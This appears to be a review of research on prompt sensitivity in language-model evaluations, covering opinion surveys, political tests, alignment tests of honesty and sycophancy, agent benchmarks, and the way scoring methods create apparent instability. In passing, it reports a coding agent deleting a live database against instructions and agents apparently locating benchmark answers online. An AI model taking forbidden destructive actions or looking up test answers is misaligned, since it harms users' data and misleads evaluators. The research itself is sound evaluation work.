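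None of this measures the effect of choosing a different definition. The prompts for each task reflected the same underlying categories, and the human labels were treated as the one correct answer. The researchers also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably include many of the borderline cases where competing definitions give different answers.

Changing the definition of a protest can greatly change the number counted without changing a comparison between groups. Suppose a researcher compares protests in two states. If strikes make up 10% of protests in both, excluding them lowers both counts by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. If strikes make up 5% in one state and 40% in the other, the comparison may reverse. Mamaev and colleagues cite a precedent from before language models, in which the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis analysed the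 causes of civil war under twelve competing definitions. Income and population remained strong predictors throughout, but the predictive power of terrain, oil and ethnic diversity depended on the definition.

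## Questionnaires on opinions, values and alignment, where no answer is correct

A question such as "How important is family in your life?" has no correct answer, unlike a labeling task in which a codebook defines what counts as a protest. Researchers put many such questions to language models. Some want a cheap substitute for human respondents, so they have the model answer as a particular kind of person and can compare its answers with real survey results. Others want to know which views a model expresses, because millions of people use it. They have no such standard and can measure only how far the model's answers agree with each other.

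Agreement between answers is harder to interpret than accuracy because, when no answer is correct, a changed answer doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. If a model agrees under one wording that the rich pay too much tax and disagrees under another, it may have no settled tendency, or it may be nearly indifferent and forced to choose. Stable answers can also be hard to interpret. A model that replied "no preference" to every sensitive question would look perfectly stable, but its replies would reveal little about how it would handle the same issue when a user asks for help with an essay.

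### Survey answers under small changes

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and put them to nine models from 2024 and earlier. They applied ten changes to the questions or the answer options and ran every version 25 times, which made 167,400 simulated interviews. To compare the answers before and after a change, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

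D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)],

where P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of the 25 runs that gave answer a in the two versions. It is zero only when the two sets of shares are identical, and they counted a model as fully robust on a question only in that case.

The same research group later built these changes into QSTN, free software for running questionnaires on language models. Their paper, *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), lists the results for each model. The figures below are the percentages of questions with identical answer shares.

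| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of all nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question paraphrased | 66 | 55 | 53 | 16 | 36 |
| Options reversed | 50 | 69 | 68 | 8 | 37 |
| One character replaced at random | 52 | 68 | 58 | 32 | 41 |
| Two letters swapped in a word | 76 | 73 | 65 | 31 | 50 |
| Five words replaced by synonyms | 58 | 60 | 71 | 32 | 50 |
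| "Don't know" option removed | 73 | 76 | 81 | 39 | 54 |

Paraphrasing the question and reversing the options did more damage than swapping letters. Combining the two was worse still for every model except Phi-3.5-mini.

The percentages look low partly because the test is strict. If a change has no effect on a model that is evenly split between two answers, two sets of 25 runs would still give identical counts only about 11% of the time. Even a model that gives its usual answer in 98% of runs would pass only about 46% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the smaller models varied more when they repeated the same prompt, so some of those models' apparent sensitivity is ordinary variation between runs. Another 25 runs of the original question would have shown how often the counts differ when nothing changes. Comparing kinds of change is safer because this variation affects every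 row of the table.

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. That holds within the Llama family, but over the eight changes that Kreutner and colleagues list, Mistral 7B averaged 64%, while Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size, averaged 62%.

All nine models also chose the original first option more often when it moved to the end of the list, with increases ranging from 5% to 2,027%. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increase and chose the option about 21 times as often. With 1,550 interviews per version, the model must have chosen it in fewer than 5% of interviews when it was listed first, so the very small starting number makes the increase look more dramatic than it is.

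Counting exact matches also gives a move from "very important" to "rather important" the same weight as a move to "not at all important". *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 questions from the same survey into eight prompts each, and 56.3% of the questions received inconsistent answers. But on 95.5% of them, more than half of the answers fell on a single option or the ones next to it. "More than half" is a lenient threshold, but the result suggests many of the changes were small.

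For *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and had people check the paraphrases. The five models they tested could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent with itself but disagreed with the other models more often, which isn't an error because the questions have no correct answers. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences more to training and reasoning design than to size, but five models that differ in all three are too few to separate the causes. A model that often answers "Neither" can score well on stability without expressing a view.

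### Comparison with human respondents

People's survey answers also depend on wording and order. Respondents tend to favour early options when they read a questionnaire and late ones when they hear it read aloud, and many choose a middle option if there is one. They also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which is called acquiescence bias. "Is the weather good?" can therefore get different answers from "Is the weather good or bad?", so survey designers try to avoid the first form. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that turning questions into yes/no form also changed models' answers, across tasks and languages.

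Models only partly resemble people in how they answer questionnaires. In Rupprecht and colleagues' study, models preferred the last option, as people do in spoken interviews. On scales with eleven options, every model except the smallest chose the middle one significantly more often than any other. But when the "don't know" option is removed, some people move to the middle of the scale, and no model did this consistently. The study extended a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues, which found that models generally failed to reproduce human response biases. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) report in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that the models without these biases included GPT-3.5 and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, which did not share people's preferences about option order.

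A good substitute for human respondents would also be unaffected by changes that people ignore. Tjuatja and colleagues found that models reacted to changes that have no significant effect on people, such as typos, even when the models also showed a human-like bias. In the later study, a typo of one random character changed Llama 3.3 70B's answer shares on nearly half of the questions, though some of that is again variation between runs.

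When models stand in for people, researchers can check the results against real surveys. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models answer as each of 7,530 participants in an American election survey, rating 16 social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They asked the questions one at a time in separate conversations, one at a time in the same conversation, or all together in a single prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the single prompt brought the distribution of answers within population subgroups about 8% closer to the real one than separate conversations did. The average error for individual participants barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.7 points. The single prompt also cut the computing time from about three hours and 20 minutes to one hour and 35 minutes. Gemma 3 4B, however, matched the subgroups best when it answered each question separately.

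A model's answers can closely match a human group's by accident. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The answers depended heavily on the order and letters of the options, and when the researchers randomised the order to cancel these biases, the answers moved towards an even spread over all options. Such a model will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. For example, if one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 80 to 20, a model that answers at random will look much more like the first. This result would be stable across repeated studies, even though the model has no leaning towards either group. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, but the same check applies to newer ones.

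### Whether the format creates the opinion

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Respondents choose one of four options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test then places them on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt.

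Models often don't choose an answer unless they are pressed to. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and the four options without requiring a choice. Even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements, and the four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together gave only one usable answer. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63% presented arguments for both sides. If a model stays neutral by default, the side it takes when pressed is weak evidence of a political view.

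The next experiment compared ten wordings of the opening question on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that answered most reliably when forced. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the statements, moved its overall position from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4).

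Röttger and colleagues describe this as making the model look 117% more left-leaning and 126% more libertarian. The percentages are large because the starting values are close to zero. The model moved about three points on axes that run from −10 to 10. That is still more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, but a test that places them so close together may not measure political differences very well. Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

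Open-ended writing changed the answers more systematically. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in formats such as a blog post or podcast. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, while neither switched the other way on any. Random changes to uncertain answers should have gone in both directions, so the format itself probably affected how likely the models were to agree. Answers within the open-ended format were somewhat more stable, with contradictions on 10 statements for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5.

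*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models. It cites Rozado's finding that models' political leanings keep the same direction across questionnaires. That finding supports broad claims, such as that a model leans left when it has to choose. It doesn't answer the objection about format, because different questionnaires can share the same fixed-choice format. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a particular setting and using tests that resemble the way people use the model.

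Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made a similar argument about cultural values, using five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions with results from 15 countries and reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Reversing the scale could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble. However, the comparison doesn't show that models are less consistent than individual people, because national results average out the differences between a country's residents.

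In a less direct test by Khan and colleagues, the models compared or rated job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers varied the rating scale, the role the model played, whether it gave reasons first, and whether it compared the two letters or rated each separately. Of 24 effects, 14 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of these changes alter the task. Giving reasons first, for example, may lead a model to a better-considered rating, so a different rating is not necessarily a sign of instability.

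Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality, based on forced choices between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two answer scales. When the scale had four options and no neutral one, GPT-4o's answers ranked some countries above others. When it had a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

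Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice. Another possibility is that training taught the model to claim neutrality on such questions, while a weaker preference still affects its choices when it can't stay neutral. The two scales can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to give the model a task with no neutral answer, such as dividing a fixed aid budget, and see whether it favors the same countries. Khan and colleagues say that measured values may be stable in some narrow cases and that their results don't make such evaluations invalid in principle.

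### Evidence that large models are fairly consistent

Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Their measure of inconsistency is zero when all answer distributions are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between "supports" and "opposes". For related questions on American topics, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 and the 84 human participants 0.29. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, across paraphrases and related questions.

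Consistency depended on the topic. The chat version of Llama 3 had an inconsistency score of about 0 on women's rights and 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. The base version, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, scored about 0.1 and 0.2. People's consistency also varied a lot between topics, so the chat version's pattern was more human-like, even though it was less consistent on average.

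Moore and colleagues disagree with Röttger and colleagues partly because the two studies used different models and questions. Röttger and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on one small model and GPT-3.5, using statements from the Political Compass that are mostly contentious, while Moore and colleagues also included topics such as Thanksgiving. Röttger and colleagues also count a statement as contradictory if any of ten wordings changes the side the model takes, whereas Moore and colleagues average over all wordings, so one odd answer matters less. Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, because Khan and colleagues found large format effects in models at least as big as those Moore and colleagues tested.

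Moore and colleagues also tested people, which is an advantage over Röttger and colleagues, who say that models are clearly much more unstable than humans but had no human participants. Moore and colleagues' comparison is still uneven, because a model's answer is a set of probabilities while a person's is simply yes or no. A model that moves from 60% "yes" to 40% has changed its preferred answer but scores far lower on inconsistency than a person who switches from yes to no. The paraphrase test, however, favours people, since each participant saw all versions of a question and could remember their earlier answers.

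Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value. They also tried to steer the models by adding the names of values, such as "universalism", to a standard questionnaire. Unrelated names often affected the answers more than the relevant one did, so models that answered consistently still did not respond sensibly to a direct mention of the relevant value.

### Rewording tests of honesty, persuasion and protection

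Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by being honest. Unlike in opinion surveys, researchers prefer one kind of behaviour, but there is usually no answer key. A judge, often another language model, decides whether each reply shows the behaviour, and the score is the share of replies that do. If the score depends on an arbitrary choice of wording, it is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

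In 2026, participants in a training course for AI safety researchers spent five days testing how changes to prompts affect the answers of 14 models. They took prompts from one test of honesty and one of attempts to persuade the user, and wrote their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 variations of the prompts, from typos to changes of tone. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, so unlike most of the questionnaire studies, this one measured how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

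Most effects were inconsistent across models or tests. Larger changes to the wording did not reliably have larger effects, and more capable models were not reliably more stable. On the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' scores changed more after a variation than between repeats of the original, which suggests that wording had some effect. The one consistent result was that presenting the request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, mainly in less capable models. This may not count as a rewording, since a hypothetical request describes a different situation.

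The project was too small to support many firm conclusions. It used only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so the results may not hold for other prompts. Each model's honesty score for a variation is based on eight replies. If half of a model's replies are honest, chance gives such a score a standard deviation of about 18 points, which would make a real effect of 10 points almost impossible to detect. With so many combinations of variation and test, a few apparent effects would also arise by chance.

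*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtectionBench, a test with 285 prompts in which a person or animal is at little risk while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador stands in five centimetres of water and an e-book reader has just fallen in beside it. The model says which it would deal with first. The researchers don't treat either choice as morally correct, but they can predict which way the choice should move when the facts change, as in CheckList's directional tests. In ten control prompts, the person or animal faced the greater danger, as when a cat falls from a high balcony while a cup falls towards a padded box. All nine models chose the person or animal in at least 85% of replies to these prompts.

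To test rewording, Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased every prompt once. Two other models rejected any version that changed the meaning or the task, or read badly, which left 262 pairs. Four models answered each paraphrase four times. The table shows the percentage of replies that put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
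| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69 | 11.74 | −2.96 | −6.30 to 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37 | 19.47 | +2.10 | −4.82 to 9.06 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70 | 15.65 | −1.05 | −5.64 to 3.78 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63 | 73.00 | −5.63 | −22.27 to 9.78 |

Every interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift. For DeepSeek and Kimi, the results also make a large change in the average unlikely. Jev's interval is so wide that the true change could be a 22-point fall. The intervals are wide because the prompts are variations on only 34 basic scenes, so the 262 pairs provide much less information than 262 unrelated pairs would.

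The check also compares only averages, so opposite changes on individual prompts could cancel out. Measuring those changes would take many more runs, since Kimi K3 gave both choices on about a third of the original prompts in only four repeats. GPT-5.6 Terra classified the written replies to the paraphrases, while other models had classified nearly all the replies to the originals, so a small difference between the judges could hide an effect of wording or look like one. Li and colleagues say that their result does not extend to arbitrary rewording.

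This finding may not extend to other settings of the same models either, because all four answered at their lowest reasoning setting. Elsewhere in the study, the amount of reasoning changed the answers far more than these paraphrases did. GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of replies without reasoning and in 2.5% at its highest reasoning setting.

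## Trials on agents and workplace tasks

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. A program called a scaffold lets it search the web, run code or change database records, then returns the result and prompts it for the next step. Rewording a request to an agent can change a long chain of actions rather than a single reply, because the first step depends on the wording and each later step depends on the earlier ones. Agents also read a lot of text from their tools, so researchers can vary that too, for example by renaming a database field, changing "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", or making a tool fail.

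Agents can reach the same correct result in different ways, so studies usually compare results rather than steps. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), for example, treats two runs as equivalent if they reach the same end state, even if their text differs.

### Rewordings, format changes and tool failures

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026 and included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers that the agent finds by browsing the web, using code or reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from airline customers, played by another language model, and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier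 review had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times with the original wording. The researchers then made three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a real user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer kept up the new style for the whole conversation.
- Tools used different field names, date formats and response layouts.
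- Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

The robustness score for each change is

R = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1).

The table gives averages over the 15 agents, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. These figures are calculated from two Princeton sources, the team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website and the *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

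| Change | Both benchmarks | GAIA only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded request | 0.86 (0.76–0.96) | 0.82 (0.66–1.00) |
| Different tool formats | 0.95 (0.82–1.00) | 0.98 (0.91–1.00) |
| Tool failures | 0.97 (0.81–1.00) | 0.97 (0.62–1.00) |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial rewording, a pattern they call counterintuitive. GPT-5.2 on GAIA is an exception, scoring lower with tool failures (0.62) than with rewordings (0.73).

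The newest models' gains in prompt robustness were reportedly modest in general, though some were larger. On GAIA, the robustness score rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.91 for GPT-5.5, and from 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. High accuracy did not guarantee a high robustness score, and one agent that answered 68.5% of the original questions correctly scored only 0.77.

Rewording hurt agents less on τ-bench, where the average score was about 0.90. The researchers argue that a customer request leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, while an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may run an entirely different search. Another possibility is that some agents were finding GAIA's answers online. The researchers found agents going straight to web pages that host the benchmark, and blocked the common ones before producing these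 figures. If other copies remained, searching for a question's original wording would be more likely to find one than searching for a paraphrase.

### What the robustness score leaves out

The score is simple to compute, but very different results can produce the same value. Suppose five agents attempt 100 tasks once with the original wording and once with a new one:

| Agent | Solved, original | Solved, reworded | Tasks lost | Tasks gained | Score |
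| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| C | 60 | 72 | 0 | 12 | 1.00 |
| D | 60 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 0.90 |
| E | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |

Agents A, B and C all get a perfect score, even though the new wording changed 30 of B's results and 12 of C's. D and E each failed six tasks they had solved with the original wording, but E's score is much lower because it had solved fewer tasks to begin with.

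Improvements like agent C's are quite possible. One sample GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording of it asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Because the measure is capped at 1, it would not show a benchmark-wide gain from such help.

A model that solves few tasks can still get a high score for rewording, because the score divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives this 2024 model a perfect 1.00 on τ-bench, where it solved only 20.5% of the original tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page, but it solved 60.3% of the original tasks and about 53% of the reworded ones. For someone choosing an agent for customers who phrase things in many ways, accuracy on the reworded tasks is probably a better guide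 than the ratio.

The cap also pulls the average score below 1 even when rewording has no effect. If an agent's true accuracy is 60% and chance makes the second measurement either 58% or 62%, the ratios are 0.97 and 1.03. The cap lowers 1.03 to 1, so the average is 0.98. However, this effect can't explain the low scores for rewording, because the other two changes use the same formula and average 0.97–0.98 on GAIA.

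Offsetting changes are harder to rule out, because agents often get different results from identical prompts. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency, which for each task is

C = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task solved in four runs out of five has a consistency of 0.36. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, four contain one success and one failure. In general, the share of pairs that differ is 0.625 × (1 − C), which makes it possible to work out a repeat floor for success. Average consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, so two identical runs would differ on 10–26% of tasks. For GPT-5.5, the figure is 25%, even though its rewording score of 0.91 corresponds to a net loss of only about 6 points.

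The score does not measure how many more tasks get a different result when the wording changes too. The researchers have five repeats and five rewordings of every task, so they could find out by comparing results task by task.

### Why tool failures may look easier

The comparison between tool failures and rewordings is uneven because a rewording affects every task from the start, while most injected faults never reach the agent. The published procedure for injecting faults includes up to three automatic retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the agent sees a fault only if all three fail. With faults injected into 20% of tool calls, the share that fail after retries is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would therefore see at least one failure on only about a third of its tasks. This may partly explain why agents handle tool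 failures well.

The tool-format results also cast some doubt on the idea that informal typing makes agents less accurate. On GAIA, the tool-format condition changed the questions as well as the tools' output. Rabanser and colleagues give an example in which the question is in lower case, has "Please" and "Thank you" added, and uses a different date format. Agents lost very little accuracy under these changes. The GPT-4o rewordings changed the questions more, and the only filter the researchers describe removed leftover formatting and very short texts, so some rewordings may have dropped or blurred a detail. GAIA accepts only answers that match the official one almost exactly, so an agent could be marked wrong because a rewording blurred the request for a particular unit.

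All these scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model, and Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models and found that changing only the scaffold shifted accuracy by as much as 28 points (for Claude Opus 4.7). The largest loss from rewording in the GAIA results was about 16 points. A different scaffold could also make an agent more or less sensitive to wording, for example by having it restate the request before acting.

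### Business tasks

The software company ServiceNow tested eleven models on office work that takes a single reply. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) started from 420 IT support problems, such as a faulty login policy. They used GPT-4.1 to turn each problem into material for four tasks: summarising a support case, summarising a chat, answering a question from documents, and extracting details into a form. Each model did the tasks with the original prompts and with altered ones.

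GPT-4.1 also judged whether the two replies differed in content. If they did, the researchers compared their quality, using GPT-4.1's ratings for three of the tasks and the correct details for the fourth. Their robustness score is 1 minus the share of items on which both the content and the quality changed. The table shows that share as a percentage, with the repeat floor in the first row.

| Change | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 | Ministral 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
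| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (identical prompt) | 5.7 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Spelling, spacing, tone or paraphrase | 14.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 23.9 |
| Different output format, such as JSON | 16.0 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 25.5 |
| Input in one language, reply in another | 17.9 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 46.6 |
| Whole task in another language | 20.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 43.0 |
| Parts of the prompt in a different order | 23.7 | 8.8 | 21.1 | 36.7 |

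Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, changed less often than GPT-5.2 after rewordings and typos, so it has the better score in that row. But GPT-5.2 also changed more often when the prompt stayed the same. Rewording raised GPT-5.2's rate of change by 2.6 points above that baseline and Ministral's by 5.8 points, so GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to the wording itself.

Bogavelli and colleagues report that minor changes reduce performance by up to 40 percentage points. This seems to refer to Llama 3.1 8B, whose robustness score fell from 92.8 with identical prompts to 53.4 when it had to reply in a different language from the input, which is a large change to the task. The score also treats better and worse replies the same way, so the drop does not measure a loss of quality. A model would lose as many points if all its summaries became more complete as it would if they all became less complete.

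The study distinguishes changes that users make from changes that developers make. A company can't control its customers' spelling or tone, but it chooses the order of the sections in its prompt. Reordering those sections caused the most changes on average, and a company can avoid that risk by testing one order and keeping it. But the results for reordering were also unstable. For GPT OSS 120B, an open model, the reordering score averaged 73 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21.

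### Medical questions

The evidence from healthcare is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical multiple-choice questions. It used 100 questions in each of three conditions: the original wording, medical terms replaced by synonyms, and restructured sentences. The models, none of them close to current systems, were GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, and two older medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT.

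GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% with the original wording to 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with new sentence structures. The other four models showed similar declines. The paper calls these figures accuracy in its conclusion, but its formula counts valid responses whether or not they are correct. The other measures are how often the model followed the formatting instructions and how similar its text was to a reference answer. Text similarity is a poor guide in medicine, as Alkaeed acknowledges, because adding "no" to a sentence can reverse a diagnosis while leaving most of the words the same.

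Alkaeed did not measure how much results vary when the same prompts are rerun, and with 100 questions per condition, a fall of 3 points is only about three questions. Some of the synonyms also changed the meaning. "Pyrexia" is a fair replacement for "fever", but another example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used). The study therefore gives little support to its warning that minor rewording makes medical models unsafe.

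RAmBLA, an earlier study that Alkaeed reviews, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly kept their accuracy on biomedical questions when the wording included misspellings and synonyms. Adding irrelevant sentences did more harm to smaller models, lowering performance by 20% for Llama 2 7B and 38% for Mistral.

### Evidence from real use

None of these three new studies used requests from real users. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate hurried users, Bogavelli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the support cases, and Alkaeed altered exam questions with software. As with the earlier rewording experiments, the results don't show how often people would use the wordings that cause failures.

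Rabanser and colleagues discuss failures in deployed systems, including one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that testing the instruction in different wordings would have revealed whether the agent reliably obeyed it. That is plausible, but they made this judgement afterwards, and the incident doesn't show that the wording was to blame. Their own rewording score might also have missed the problem, because it records only whether the agent completed its task. They measure forbidden actions separately.

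Companies that run agents could provide better evidence from their logs. They could collect requests that ask for the same thing, such as moving a flight to an earlier time, and run the agent on each one from the same starting point. This would show how success varies across the wordings people use, weighted by how common each one is. Comparing success rates in the logs would not isolate the effect of wording, because customers who write differently may also have different problems. Someone who writes a long, confused message may have a more complicated booking, and the agent might have failed even if the message had been clear. Developers could publish the results of these trials in a new model's system card, the document that describes its safety tests and abilities.

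## Re-scoring the same answers: how much instability comes from the marking

A model's score depends on both its replies and how the researcher marks them. If a reworded prompt leads a model to give the same correct answer in a different form, a rigid scoring method may count it as wrong and make the model look unstable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the published evidence for prompt sensitivity arose this way.

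### Three ways to read an answer

Log-likelihood scoring takes the most probable of the permitted options as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write a reply. In pattern matching, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for an expected form, such as a letter at the start. An LLM judge is a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and labels the reply as matching the correct answer or not.

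Suppose a model can correctly identify Mercury, option A, as the planet that takes the least time to orbit the Sun. It must answer with a single letter under one prompt, and with the words "I have chosen option" followed by the letter under another, as in one of Hua and colleagues' templates.

| | "Give a single letter" | "Reply: I have chosen option [letter]" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's reply | "A" | "I have chosen option A" |
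| Probabilities at the start of the reply | A 97%, B 1%, C 1%, D 1% | "I" 99.9%, B 0.04%, A 0.03%, C 0.02%, D 0.01% |
| Log-likelihood scoring | Correct | Wrong (reads B) |
| Pattern matching (a letter at the start) | Correct | Wrong (finds no letter) |
| LLM judge | Correct | Correct |

The model followed both instructions and chose Mercury both times. Under the second prompt, the log-likelihood scorer compares the probabilities of four letters that the model was unlikely to write, and the order of such tiny probabilities may be unrelated to its answer. A looser pattern would find the A, but it could also read "A good question" as a choice of option A.

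Open-ended answers cause a similar problem. A common method counts the words a reply shares with the correct answer, so "fifty years" gets only half marks if the answer key has "50 years".

The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem of evaluation. Researchers can restrict the answers so that a simple program can check them, accept the errors of a language model used as a judge, or pay people to mark. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic methods with human readers on multiple-choice questions. Language models that extracted the chosen option agreed with people most closely, followed by pattern matching and then methods based on probabilities.

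Some evaluators now combine pattern matching with a judge. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses six patterns to find the chosen letter and sends only the unmatched replies to a judge. If the judge can't resolve a reply, the item is dropped from the score instead of counting as wrong. This avoids penalising an unusual format, but it can inflate the score of a model that rambles on hard questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 items right and 10 replies are unreadable, it scores 67% (60 of 90) instead of 60%.

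### Three scores on one benchmark

The choice of method can change a published ranking. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face investigated why LLaMA-65B scored much lower on the company's public ranking of open models than in the paper by the model's developers. Both scores came from the MMLU benchmark but were calculated with different software. The benchmark's original program compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, has the model produce an answer and gives credit only if it is the correct letter. The leaderboard's software, the LM Evaluation Harness, compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the option's text.

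| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by about 7 points under two programs and trailed it by 4 under the third. The prompts also differed slightly (the Harness, for example, left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices"), so the scoring method may not fully explain why the results differed. The Harness's maintainers later changed its MMLU test to match the original.

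Biderman and colleagues, who develop the Harness, cite this comparison and add a more extreme case. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the options' text. It scored 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when it had to choose a letter. Its replies suggested that it was not following the lettered format. If that format had been standard at the time, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

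### First words and written answers

Two related studies compared the most probable letter at the start of a reply with the option the model then chose in writing. *My Answer is C* (2024) explains that the two can differ because chat models may open with a phrase such as "Sure" or refuse to answer a sensitive question. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, measured how much this mismatch affects robustness. They told four open models to reply with only a single letter, and trained a small language model to identify the option chosen in each reply. It was correct for over 99% of test replies.

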